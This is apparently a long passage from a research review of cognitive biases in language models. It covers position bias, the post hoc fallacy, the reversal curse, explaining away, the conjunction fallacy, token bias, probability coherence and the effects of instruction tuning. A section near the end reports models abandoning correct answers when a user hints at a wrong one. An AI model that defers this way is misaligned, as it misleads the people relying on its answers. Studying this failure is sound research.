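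Attention sinks also require training, although causal masking may make the first token a convenient place for them. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, sinks appeared only after one or two thousand training steps and did not form when there was too little data. Replacing the first two tokens of each training sequence with random ones moved the sink to the second token. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), the sink in GPT-2 depends on three interacting components, including a learned bias, but other models have sinks without these components.

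### Separating architecture from data

Wu and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items, followed by a new item whose label the network had to find among the eight. They controlled the position bias of the training data by choosing where the answer appeared. They then tested the networks on pairs of sequences with the same items but with the correct answer in different places.

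When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured earlier positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. This bias must have come from the design or the training procedure, because the data did not favour any position. A U-shaped bias, which favours both ends, appeared only when the training answers came from the first and last positions, and only in networks with position encodings. Networks with a causal mask but no encodings learned to favour the beginning but not the end. When the answers were always in the middle, networks with encodings learned to favour the middle.

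Changing the data can also reduce the bias in a full-sized model. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes training Mistral-7B further on questions whose answers depended on short segments placed throughout inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model was much better at using information in the middle of its input. The architecture may still make this skill harder to learn, but it did not prevent the model from learning it.

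A more decisive experiment would start three copies of a full transformer from the same random weights and train them on lists too long to recall perfectly. One copy would have to recall every position equally often, another mostly the two ends, and the third mostly the middle. Researchers would measure recall and Chowdhury's kind of influence throughout training. If the architecture determines the bias, all three copies should recall the middle worst, including the one trained most on recalling it. If the recall demands determine the bias, the curves should be flat, U-shaped and highest in the middle, respectively. Wu and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate outcome, in which the curves follow the demands but tilt towards the beginning. Repeating the experiment with a network that reads in both directions would show whether causal masking causes the tilt.

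The recall demands of natural text are unknown, so even a clear answer for lists would not settle what happens in pretraining. Wu and colleagues suggest that writers often put important information at the beginning and end, perhaps because human attention favours those places. To test this, researchers would have to measure how often predicting the next token requires information from each part of the preceding text.

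## How the order of events in text leads to false causal inferences

Someone takes a pill, feels better the next day and concludes that the pill worked. This is the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". It has the form

X happened before Y, so X caused Y.

The order of events is evidence about causes, because an effect can't come before its cause. Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum (2023), in *One- and two-year-olds' causal interventions*, report that children grasp this within their second year. If X happened before Y, Y did not cause X. X may have caused Y, or the two may have no causal connection. The fallacy is to overlook the second possibility. Other evidence can help decide between them. *Put the World Back* (2026) points out that knowing the delay between two events is more useful than knowing their order alone, because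 the delay has to fit a plausible mechanism.

A second kind of order in text is the order in which a writer mentions events, which can differ from the order in which they happened. For example, "The window broke after the ball hit it" mentions the effect first. If writers usually mention causes first, a model could predict text fairly well by treating the first event mentioned as the cause, without working out what happened when. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) measured how often the cause came first in the Pile for 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When the two terms occurred within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time, so a model that relied on this cue alone would be wrong about two times in five.

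### A hundred invented events

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether models can infer causal relations that they have not read about. They invented 100 events, named "event1" to "event100", and used a program to choose which events caused which. The program then chose which events came earlier and which shared a location, with every cause preceding its effects.

The program used this plan to write 40,000 short passages and set aside a tenth for validation. Some statements were about time ("event40 happened before event28"), some were about place, and others were counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if an event had not occurred. The researchers trained Llama 2 on these statements through continued pretraining, mostly using the version with 7 billion weights. They trained a separate copy on each kind of statement and another on all three. The passages contained no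 explicit statement that one event caused another.

To test a model on a pair of events, X and Y, the researchers usually compared three answers: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. Each answer was a sentence ending in an event number, and they scored it by the probability the model gave that number, such as "2" after "event1 can cause event". They averaged each answer's scores over several wordings and took the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

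### The position heuristic

For one model, every training statement named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". For another, every statement named the later event first, as in "Y followed X". The two sets of statements carried the same information. The test pairs were true causes and effects, with X as the cause:

| Order in training | Correct on sentences like "X causes Y" | Correct on sentences like "Y is caused by X" |
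|---|---|---|
| X always first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y always first | 0% | 100% |

The models identified the cause only when the test sentence mentioned the events in the same order as the training sentences. Joshi and colleagues call this reliance on order the position heuristic. For example, after training on "event1 happened before event2", a model would prefer "event1 is caused by event2" to "event2 is caused by event1", even though event2 happened later. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 also relied on position.

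Statements about place had a similar effect, although they gave no information about time. When X always came first in training, the model chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of pairs that had no causal connection.

These models probably had not inferred any causal relation. Replacing the causal test sentences with ones like "X is related to Y" barely changed the results, which were 98.14% in the trained order and 0.92% in the other. The test measures how probable one event number is after another, and training had made "2" probable after "event1" almost regardless of the words between them. The heuristic may therefore be a one-way association between two names.

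### The reversal curse

Researchers had already found one-way associations in models' knowledge of facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", then gave it descriptions and asked for the names. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training. When the name had come first, it was never right, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. This failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" is the reversal curse. Models can, however, easily reverse facts given in the prompt.

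Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B from A, gradient descent changes what it stores about A. That step does not reward the model for predicting A from B. The reversal curse may also affect real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. People also find it harder to recall a list backwards, but the researchers know of no human effect this extreme.

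The test format could explain why a model under the reversal curse fails to answer, while one using the position heuristic gives a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, a model with no usable association from event2 back to event1 still has to choose an option, and it gives the highest score to the sentence in the familiar order.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B in a statement does not always produce a valid one. For example, the valid reverse of "smoking causes cancer" is "cancer is caused by smoking", not "cancer causes smoking".

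Training on both orders helps with both problems. Joshi and colleagues found that reversing the order in a tenth of the statements was enough to reduce the position heuristic. Berglund and colleagues included some facts in both orders, but this didn't help the model reverse the other facts. These results are compatible because the program in Joshi and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment chose the order separately for each statement, so the same pair of events could appear in both orders.

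Later work confirmed the reversal curse and linked it to the direction of prediction. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on invented families. Under the best conditions, a model that had read only "A is the father of B" could nearly always answer "Who is the son of A?", so it had learned how the two relations correspond. It did much worse on "Who is the father of B?", which requires recalling A from B. For facts about people's jobs, which the training data gave in both orders, the difference between the two directions almost disappeared.

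Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that next-token training still left a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, at almost 0% on reversed facts. They then placed a copy of each fact, with some words hidden, before the full version, so that the model had to fill in the gaps. Accuracy on fictional celebrities rose to 45.0%, but it was zero if the hidden words never included the name. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, proposed another remedy, which is to train on every text twice, once with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

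### From "before" to "because"

With the order of mention randomized, Joshi and colleagues could see how Llama 2 used the meaning of "before". The 7-billion-parameter version correctly inferred that the later event had not caused the earlier one in 76.85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But it also tended to infer that the earlier event had caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy. All three sizes of the model did this more often than the one-third expected from guessing among three answers, and the larger the model, the more often it did so.

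One third is too low a baseline, because someone who ruled out the impossible answer and guessed between the other two would choose "X causes Y" half the time without committing any fallacy. A more convincing version of the test offers only two answers, that X causes Y or that it does not. On that version, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the causal answer in 71.29% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

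All the pairs in this test were causes and effects in the invented world, so the models' conclusions were true, but the statements they had read did not justify them. A stronger test would use events that happen in sequence but have no causal connection.

This also complicates the remedy. Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements about some pairs, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". On pairs without such statements, the model now answered "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". They conclude that fine-tuning can correct the fallacy. However, "no causal relation" was false for these pairs. The model may have learned that sequence doesn't prove causation, or merely that most events are unrelated. (The reported percentages fit a world with 108 causal links among 4,950 possible pairs.)

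Llama 2 was better at inferring that there was no cause. When it had read that two events happened in different places, it correctly answered that neither caused the other 84.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Being in different places rules out only direct causes, since a storm in one city can delay flights in another.

The 7-billion-parameter model failed to infer causes from counterfactuals, although "without X, Y would not have happened" is much better evidence of a cause than "X happened before Y". It identified the cause in 28.70% of cases, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and recognised the absence of a cause in 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Larger models improved only at recognising the absence of a cause. Joshi and colleagues conclude that models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states.

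The wording of the counterfactuals may be partly responsible. In a typical statement about unrelated events, event33 had not occurred, event84 had "no other causes", and the answer to whether event84 would still happen was "yes". The phrase "no other causes" implies that event33 is a cause, which contradicts the "yes". The "yes" or "no" also came after both event numbers in training, while the test measured the probability of an event number. To use the answer, the model would have had to carry information backwards from it to the event numbers, which the reversal curse suggests is difficult.

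### What the new data could have taught

The position heuristic could have come entirely from the new training data, in which every statement used the same order. The researchers found that text in the Pile tends to mention causes first, but this tendency isn't needed to explain the heuristic, and one of their results counts against that explanation. After training on only 4,500 passages that always put the effect first, a model was correct on 94.44% of test sentences in that order and 3.70% in the reverse order. When the passages always put the cause first, the figures were 52.77% and 35.18%. If pretraining had biased Llama 2 toward cause-first order, the heuristic should have been easier to learn from the cause-first passages.

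The post hoc fallacy is different because the statements about time contained no causal words, so they could not have taught Llama 2 to treat "preceded" like "can cause". The model almost certainly learned that connection during its original pretraining, which the experiment did not control.

Ordinary text could teach a model to associate sequence with cause in at least two ways. People commit the post hoc fallacy in writing, so the model might copy it. Writers also leave out irrelevant events, so "She took the pill and felt better" suggests that the pill helped, even if the writer makes no mistake. In the second case, inferring a cause from a sequence would often be reasonable in a story but a mistake in a list of randomly generated statements. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models from scratch on two altered corpora, one without mistaken causal claims and one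 with many added sequences of unrelated events. If the model copies the fallacy from people, removing the mistaken claims should weaken it.

### Stories told backwards

No published study appears to have repeated the Llama 2 training experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Tests of newer models use prompts instead, so they can't show what in training leads a model to infer cause from the order of events.

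Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B short stories that stated what caused what. Some stories put effects before their causes. One described a charity fundraiser, then the successful wine tasting that led to it, then the art exhibition that led to the tasting. GPT-4o did very well on stories told forwards and much worse on those told backwards, and asking it to reason step by step hardly helped. When the researchers had it write out the whole causal chain and read the answer directly from that, the direction of the story no longer mattered. The benefit disappeared when the model answered with both the chain and the story in its prompt, which suggests that it could extract the right order but often didn't use it.

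In *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) asked native English speakers to rate pairs of sentences joined by "then", "after", "so" or "because". They gave the same pairs to seven models and counted the word with the highest average human rating as correct. The best model, GPT-4o, scored below 80%. Models often chose "so" where people preferred "then", and most did best when the cause came first. By this standard, the models inferred causes from sequences more readily than people do, although the average ratings don't show individual people's mistakes. *CaT-Bench*, a test on cooking recipes, found that models similarly tended to claim that one step depended on another.

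Models that reason before answering can also be affected by the order in which events are mentioned. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) reports that even these models often answered inconsistently when asked whether one event causes another and then whether the second is caused by the first, especially for false causal claims. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that mentioning the effect first lowered some models' accuracy, particularly when the text contained no explicit causal words.

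The most recent evidence is about time rather than cause. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on which of two events in a story happened first. All four were less accurate when the story told the later event first, with GPT-6-Luna falling from 43.6% to 28.2%. A regression that controlled for the correct answer found no significant effect of narration order. But the prompt also listed the events, and on these questions the correct answer always determined which event was listed first, so controlling for the correct answer also removed the effect of list order. Gemini's errors followed the order of the list more than the order of the story.

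## The view that the resemblance to humans is partial or an artefact of the test

Many claims that language models make human-like errors compare a model's answers with results from other psychology experiments that used different materials. Joshi and colleagues, for example, found that Llama 2 tends to commit the post hoc fallacy, but they did not give the same test to people. Sceptics object that people and models often make different errors when they answer the same questions. They also argue that a test can itself produce the resemblance, because models were trained on descriptions of famous experiments or respond to accidental features of the wording.

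### Two causes of one effect

Suppose a machine can overheat because of a faulty fan or a blocked filter. Each fault is present half the time, regardless of the other, and each causes overheating in 80% of the cases in which it is present. If both are present, the machine stays cool only when neither takes effect, so it overheats with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. The four combinations of faults are equally common, so the probability that an overheated machine has a faulty fan is

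(0.96 + 0.8) / (0.96 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) = 0.69.

Someone who then learns that the filter is blocked can rule out the two combinations with a clear filter. The probability of a faulty fan falls to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8), or 0.55, because the blocked filter already explains the overheating. Psychologists call this drop explaining away.

Before anyone knows whether the machine has overheated, the state of the filter is not evidence about the fan, so the probability of a faulty fan stays at 0.5. Someone who thinks a blocked filter makes a faulty fan more likely commits a Markov violation, which means treating two variables as related when the causal structure makes them independent. In many experiments, people have explained away too weakly and committed Markov violations.

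Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 models 11 questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. Every question concerned two causes of one effect. In one story, for example, urbanisation and a low interest in religion each lead to high social mobility. The students and the models rated how likely one of the three was, from 0 to 100, given information about the others. The stories stated no probabilities, so no single answer was right or wrong, but the researchers could compare answers to different questions. They measured explaining away as

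P(first cause | effect, second cause absent) − P(first cause | effect, second cause present).

In the machine example, this is 1 − 0.55, or 0.45. The students scored about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. The students also rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Most models gave nearly the same rating either way, but a minority made the same error as the students. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study of four models, found that GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro violated independence more than people did and failed to explain away at all.

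The models lacked these biases, although the rank correlation between a model's answers and the students' reached about 0.85 with step-by-step reasoning. The models and the students both rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present, which is enough to produce a high correlation without any shared bias.

It is less clear that the students were wrong. The researchers fitted Bayes nets to the answers and found that the students answered as if factors outside the story often produced the effect, while most models answered as if the stated causes were nearly the only ones. If something else makes the machine overheat half the time, the probability of a faulty fan is 0.64 with a clear filter and 0.52 with a blocked one, so a perfect reasoner would score 0.12, close to the students' 0.1. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tell the students or the models whether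 to consider unmentioned causes.

An unmentioned factor behind both causes could explain the Markov violations, but unmentioned causes of the effect can't. The wording in a sample prompt, that each cause can "independently bring about" the effect, doesn't strictly rule out that the two tend to occur together. The students answered with a slider that started at 50, which, according to the 2025 paper, may have drawn their answers towards the middle. That would weaken explaining away, but it would not make one cause seem more likely when the other is present.

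The larger study also replaced the names of the variables with random strings. This changed the pattern of answers for some models but hardly changed it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini's results did not depend on knowledge of cities or religion. No one has tested people on this version.

Another causal bias appears in both human adults and models, at least in one version of the task. Participants see which objects make a machine light up and must work out the rule. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 study found that model agents readily learned rules in which either of two objects is enough but failed on rules that require both, as adults often do and young children do not. However, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports that adults' difficulty seems to come from watching evidence chosen by someone else. Models did not consistently benefit from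 choosing their own tests, and still did worse than the best human explorers on rules that require both objects.

Models are sometimes more biased than people. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether people and models perceive correlations that do not exist. In one task, an unbiased participant would choose a minority group half the time. People chose it 46% of the time, and models chose it, on average, 31 percentage points less often than people did.

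### What "if" means to people and models

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on sentences containing "if", in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one problem, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got €50. Logically, neither answer follows, because Mary did not say what would happen if he didn't mow it. People answered "no" about 88% of the time, as if she had said "only if". In logic, this inference is a fallacy called denying the antecedent, but it is a sensible way to understand an offer.

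Other problems used sentences like "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" and stated that John was not hungry. People said that there was pizza in the oven 57% of the time, presumably because John's hunger doesn't affect whether it is there. They therefore interpreted "if" differently depending on what the sentence was about.

Most models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve kept to the literal logic, and eight read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 70B, one of the eight, gave the expected answer to 97% of the problems about offers but 17% of those like the pizza problem. A researcher who had tested it only on offers would have concluded that it shared a human fallacy, but its answers to the other problems show that it was following a rule that people don't follow.

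The accuracy scores in this study measure similarity to people, so a model can reason well and still score low. Morosi and colleagues sorted each model's answer into true or false, so a model got no credit for correctly saying there was not enough information. People also disagreed considerably about the pizza example.

### Famous problems in the training data

The sceptics' second objection applies most clearly to famous problems such as the Linda problem, which Binz and Schulz gave to GPT-3. Its solution depends on the conjunction rule,

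P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If 5% of women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and 95% of those tellers are feminists, 4.75% of the women are feminist bank tellers. People who rate the combination as more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, since Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller.

The standard conjunction fallacy problem appears in textbooks, articles and websites, usually with both the popular answer and the correct one. A model could make the error by repeating what most people said, or avoid it by repeating the explanation. Contamination can therefore create a human-like bias or hide one, and a model's answer to the original problem is weak evidence of how it judges probabilities. *Rationality Check!* (2025) names the conjunction fallacy as one of three tests that are probably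 contaminated because they are so popular. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall items from standard psychological questionnaires and how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

One way to detect memorisation is to change a famous problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement, so the description states the answer. The paper gives the response of OpenAI's o1 as an example of an answer corrupted by the original puzzle.

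*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested TypeSafe AI's Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, on original and adapted versions of the conjunction problem. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses. It answered the adapted version, about another person with a job and an activist group, incorrectly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Anyone who had used only the original would have concluded that Jev did not commit the conjunction fallacy.

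Jev violated the conjunction rule in 54% of a further 15,000 responses to 30 problems. Choosing randomly between two options would violate it about as often, so the overall rate is not evidence of a bias. But Jev's accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers, and its 500 identical mistakes on one problem were clearly not random. Jev's developers train its probabilities to match real outcomes, so its errors are only indirect evidence about what models learn from next-token prediction.

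### Token bias

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, argue that models often solve reasoning problems by recognising familiar words. They call this token bias and test for it by changing the wording of a problem while keeping its logic. They generated hundreds of new problems and gave each model two versions of each. The test relies on the problems that a model solves in only one version. If the wording makes no difference, these should divide about evenly between the two versions.

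In the best-known comparison, models saw a worked example before each of 500 new conjunction problems. The example was either the Linda problem or a similar problem about an environmentalist called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example. For Mistral Large, the numbers were 286 and 18. GPT-4o showed no reliable difference when it answered directly (14 and 18), but it did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22).

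Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the name "Linda". However, the Bob example also used a different story and listed the combination first, whereas the Linda problem lists the single event first. The single event also came first in four of the five sets of test problems, so a model that copied the position of the correct answer from the example would do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example. The models evidently relied on something superficial, but it may not have been the name.

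Another comparison kept the story and changed only the added detail. One problem describes Kai, a community leader passionate about preserving Pacific Islander heritage. It asks whether Kai is more likely to work in law enforcement, or to work in law enforcement and belong to cultural preservation organisations. In the altered version, the second option instead says that Kai works in law enforcement and learns to play the ukulele, a detail meant to be irrelevant. GPT-4o solved 360 of 400 such problems only when the detail was irrelevant, and 5 only when it fitted the description.

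Jiang and colleagues count this result against the idea that models reason, but a human-like model should also produce it. If people commit the fallacy because the extra detail fits the description, they should commit it less often when the detail is irrelevant. The researchers tested no people, so their results can't show that models are more sensitive to wording than people are. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports a related result, that replacing suggestive words with meaningless strings improves models' reasoning. This suggests that the content of the problems causes many of the errors, as it does in belief bias.

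Changes to the wording of syllogisms are better evidence of token bias, because representativeness doesn't predict that they would have any effect. The researchers took invalid arguments of the form "All roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; therefore some roses fade quickly", and replaced "all roses" with "roses" and "some" with "a subset of". Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 60 of 200 arguments only in the familiar wording and 3 only in the new one. The familiar wording didn't help every model, since Claude 3 Sonnet rejected 20 arguments only in the new wording and 1 only in the familiar one.

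### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a resemblance that contamination is unlikely to explain. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. Separate prompts asked for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of one without the other. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that equal zero if the probabilities are consistent, such as

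Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

When people make these judgements, Z₁ averages close to zero, but Z₃, which has one more positive term than negative, averages above zero. Sums with two more positive terms than negative average about twice as far above zero. All four models showed the same pattern. A model could hardly have memorised this pattern, because it appears only when someone adds up the answers to separate questions.

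Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. On this theory, people imagine a few cases, count how often the event occurs, and combine the result with a prior expectation that pulls it towards 0.5. For N imagined cases and a prior of strength β, the average judgement of an event with underlying probability θ is

N/(N + 2β) · θ + β/(N + 2β).

For example, if N is 8 and β is 1, the average judgement is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probability of rain is 0.5, of cold 0.4, of both 0.2, and of at least one 0.7. The average judgements are then 0.50, 0.42, 0.26 and 0.66, so Z₁ is still zero. Cold without rain has a probability of 0.2, so its average judgement is also 0.26, and Z₃ is 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66, or 0.10. Each judgement contains an extra 0.1, which cancels only when the sum has as many negative terms as positive ones.

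Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that next-token prediction leads models to perform a similar inference. But they also point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern of sums, so almost any tendency to answer closer to 0.5 could explain it. The models' repeated answers did vary and, like people's, varied most when their average was near 0.5. This second similarity is also weak evidence of a shared process, because answers that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

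Current models can be much more consistent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, then separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it from its possible explanations. The direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Among the less consistent models, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than the calculated ones and Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower, which does not look like one bias shared with people. However, Potash's prompts supplied evidence for each judgement and the models reasoned before answering, so the improvement may partly reflect an easier test.

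### Findings that hold up on new problems

The evidence for a resemblance to humans is strongest for belief bias in syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, gave them to both people and models, and scored the models by probability. The content effect remained. The conjunction fallacy also appears on new problems, but Jiang and colleagues did not give theirs to people. Suri and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with people on a modified Linda problem. According to *Meaningless is better*, people who chose the correct answer understood the conjunction rule, while GPT-3.5 failed to recognise it. In most models, the two causal biases fail the matched comparison with people.

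In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) address the concern that test problems may have appeared in the training data by generating problems from a psychological theory. According to the theory, people treat a statement with alternatives as a question, then take new information as an answer and drop alternatives too early. A program produced 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, with subjects such as imaginary substances. One has the same form as the problem about a hand of cards in *Humans in Humans Out*, but is about magical properties of cosmic dust and vital mercury. In both problems, the tempting conclusion overlooks a case that fits the two premises.

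On average, the 38 models gave logically correct answers 41% of the time. More capable models did no better overall, but a larger share of their errors were fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts, with a modest correlation of 0.36. Reversing the order of the premises turned 20% to 88% of these fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and premise order affects people's reasoning too. No people attempted these 383 problems, so the match is with the theory's predictions, and people might answer differently.

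Measuring a model's probabilities as well as its choices can reveal effects that the choices don't show, but these effects also need to be checked on new problems. In Imperatrice and colleagues' framing test, Jev chose a certain outcome over a risky one in almost every response, whether the prompt described gains or losses. In the original study, 72% of people chose the certain outcome when the options were described as gains, and 22% did when they were described as losses. Jev's probabilities seemed to show a hidden version of the same bias, because describing losses instead of gains raised the probability of the risky option by an average of 34 percentage points. In an adapted scenario, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points, so the resemblance did not extend beyond the famous problem.

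The sunk-cost effect, a tendency to keep investing because one has already spent money, held up better. In all 2,000 responses Jev refused to invest, but earlier spending raised the probability of investing by 5 to 9 points in both the original and the adapted problem. Anchoring also appeared, even when the anchor was clearly irrelevant. The prompt gave the total of two dice before describing a shoplifting case, and Jev's recommended sentence was 0.3 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. In the experiment with legal professionals that inspired this test, the difference was 2.5 months.

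## When biases appear and fade in training, scaling and reasoning

Anchoring and belief bias both appear on newly written problems, so something other than memory of famous experiments must cause them. The rival explanations place that cause at different stages of training. Pretraining supplies almost all the human writing a model learns from, so if models copy people or favour probable text, base models should already be biased. If human raters' preferences or the style of instruction data cause the biases, they should appear only in later training. The explanations also differ on whether biases should fade as models become more capable.

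### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

An early comparison suggested that later training was a source of these biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on belief bias and two biases in choice, the certainty effect and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is the extra appeal of a prize that is certain, which prospect theory explains by how people weight probabilities. The decoy effect occurs when adding an option that nobody should want changes which of the others people choose. For example, someone might prefer a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 to a $350 phone rated 60, but switch to the $350 phone when a $438 phone, also rated 60, is added to the list.

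For the choices, the bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option in the version meant to trigger the bias, minus the share that pick it in a control version. The target for the certainty effect is the smaller prize, which is certain in only one version. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects would score 0.45. For belief bias, the score is a model's accuracy on arguments where belief supports logic, minus its accuracy on arguments about invented things.

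| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

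Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on these measures. The results for the decoy effect were mixed.

A score near zero can mean either that a model is unbiased or that it can't do the task. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues showed the base models examples of the task format that used unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one. Most still scored low, but Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as its tuned version's. Lampinen and colleagues had also found large content effects in base models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning creates belief bias.

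### Base models in an unfamiliar format

Base models can also seem unbiased because researchers test them in a chat format that was rare in their pretraining data. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) showed how misleading this can be for a simpler failing, in which a model abandons a correct answer because of a hint such as "I think the answer is B". The misleading cues tested also included a false record of the model's own earlier answer and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

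In chat format, later training seemed to make four of the six models more suggestible. However, four of the six base models hardly ever answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When the researchers gave plain text to both the base and later-trained versions, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had seemed more suggestible. Across all six models, later training significantly reduced suggestibility in four.

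The tendency to follow misleading cues depended on a small number of attention heads. In three models, Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads to the values they had without the cue, which undid 69% to 92% of the answer changes the cue had caused. Resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%. They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's replies. In chat format, the model became at least as suggestible as one trained on 939,000 examples. None of the 200 examples contained a misleading cue, so they could not have taught the model to follow cues and must have activated a tendency left by pretraining.

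Later training still had its own effect, as the cues became more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons between preference training and the final stage of reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues did not test belief bias or the certainty effect, so the format problem is only a possible explanation for base models' low scores in 2024.

### Cross-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with a method they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction dataset and on the other's. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, contains conversations with an assistant, while T5's, Flan, contains examples of more than a thousand language tasks. To save computing power, the researchers trained only a limited set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which determine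 the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights, for a total of 12 models.

They then gave each model 32 bias scores. Thirty came from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, and the other two measured the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. Each model's scores form a point in 32-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how much the models' biases differ. Models trained on the same instructions should lie close together if the instruction data determines the biases, and models with the same base should lie close together if pretraining does.

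The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average is 1 for perfectly tight groups and about 0 when the groups overlap completely. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that looked for two groups without knowing anything about the models also reached 0.104, and a version using more detailed scores recovered the two base models with only two exceptions.

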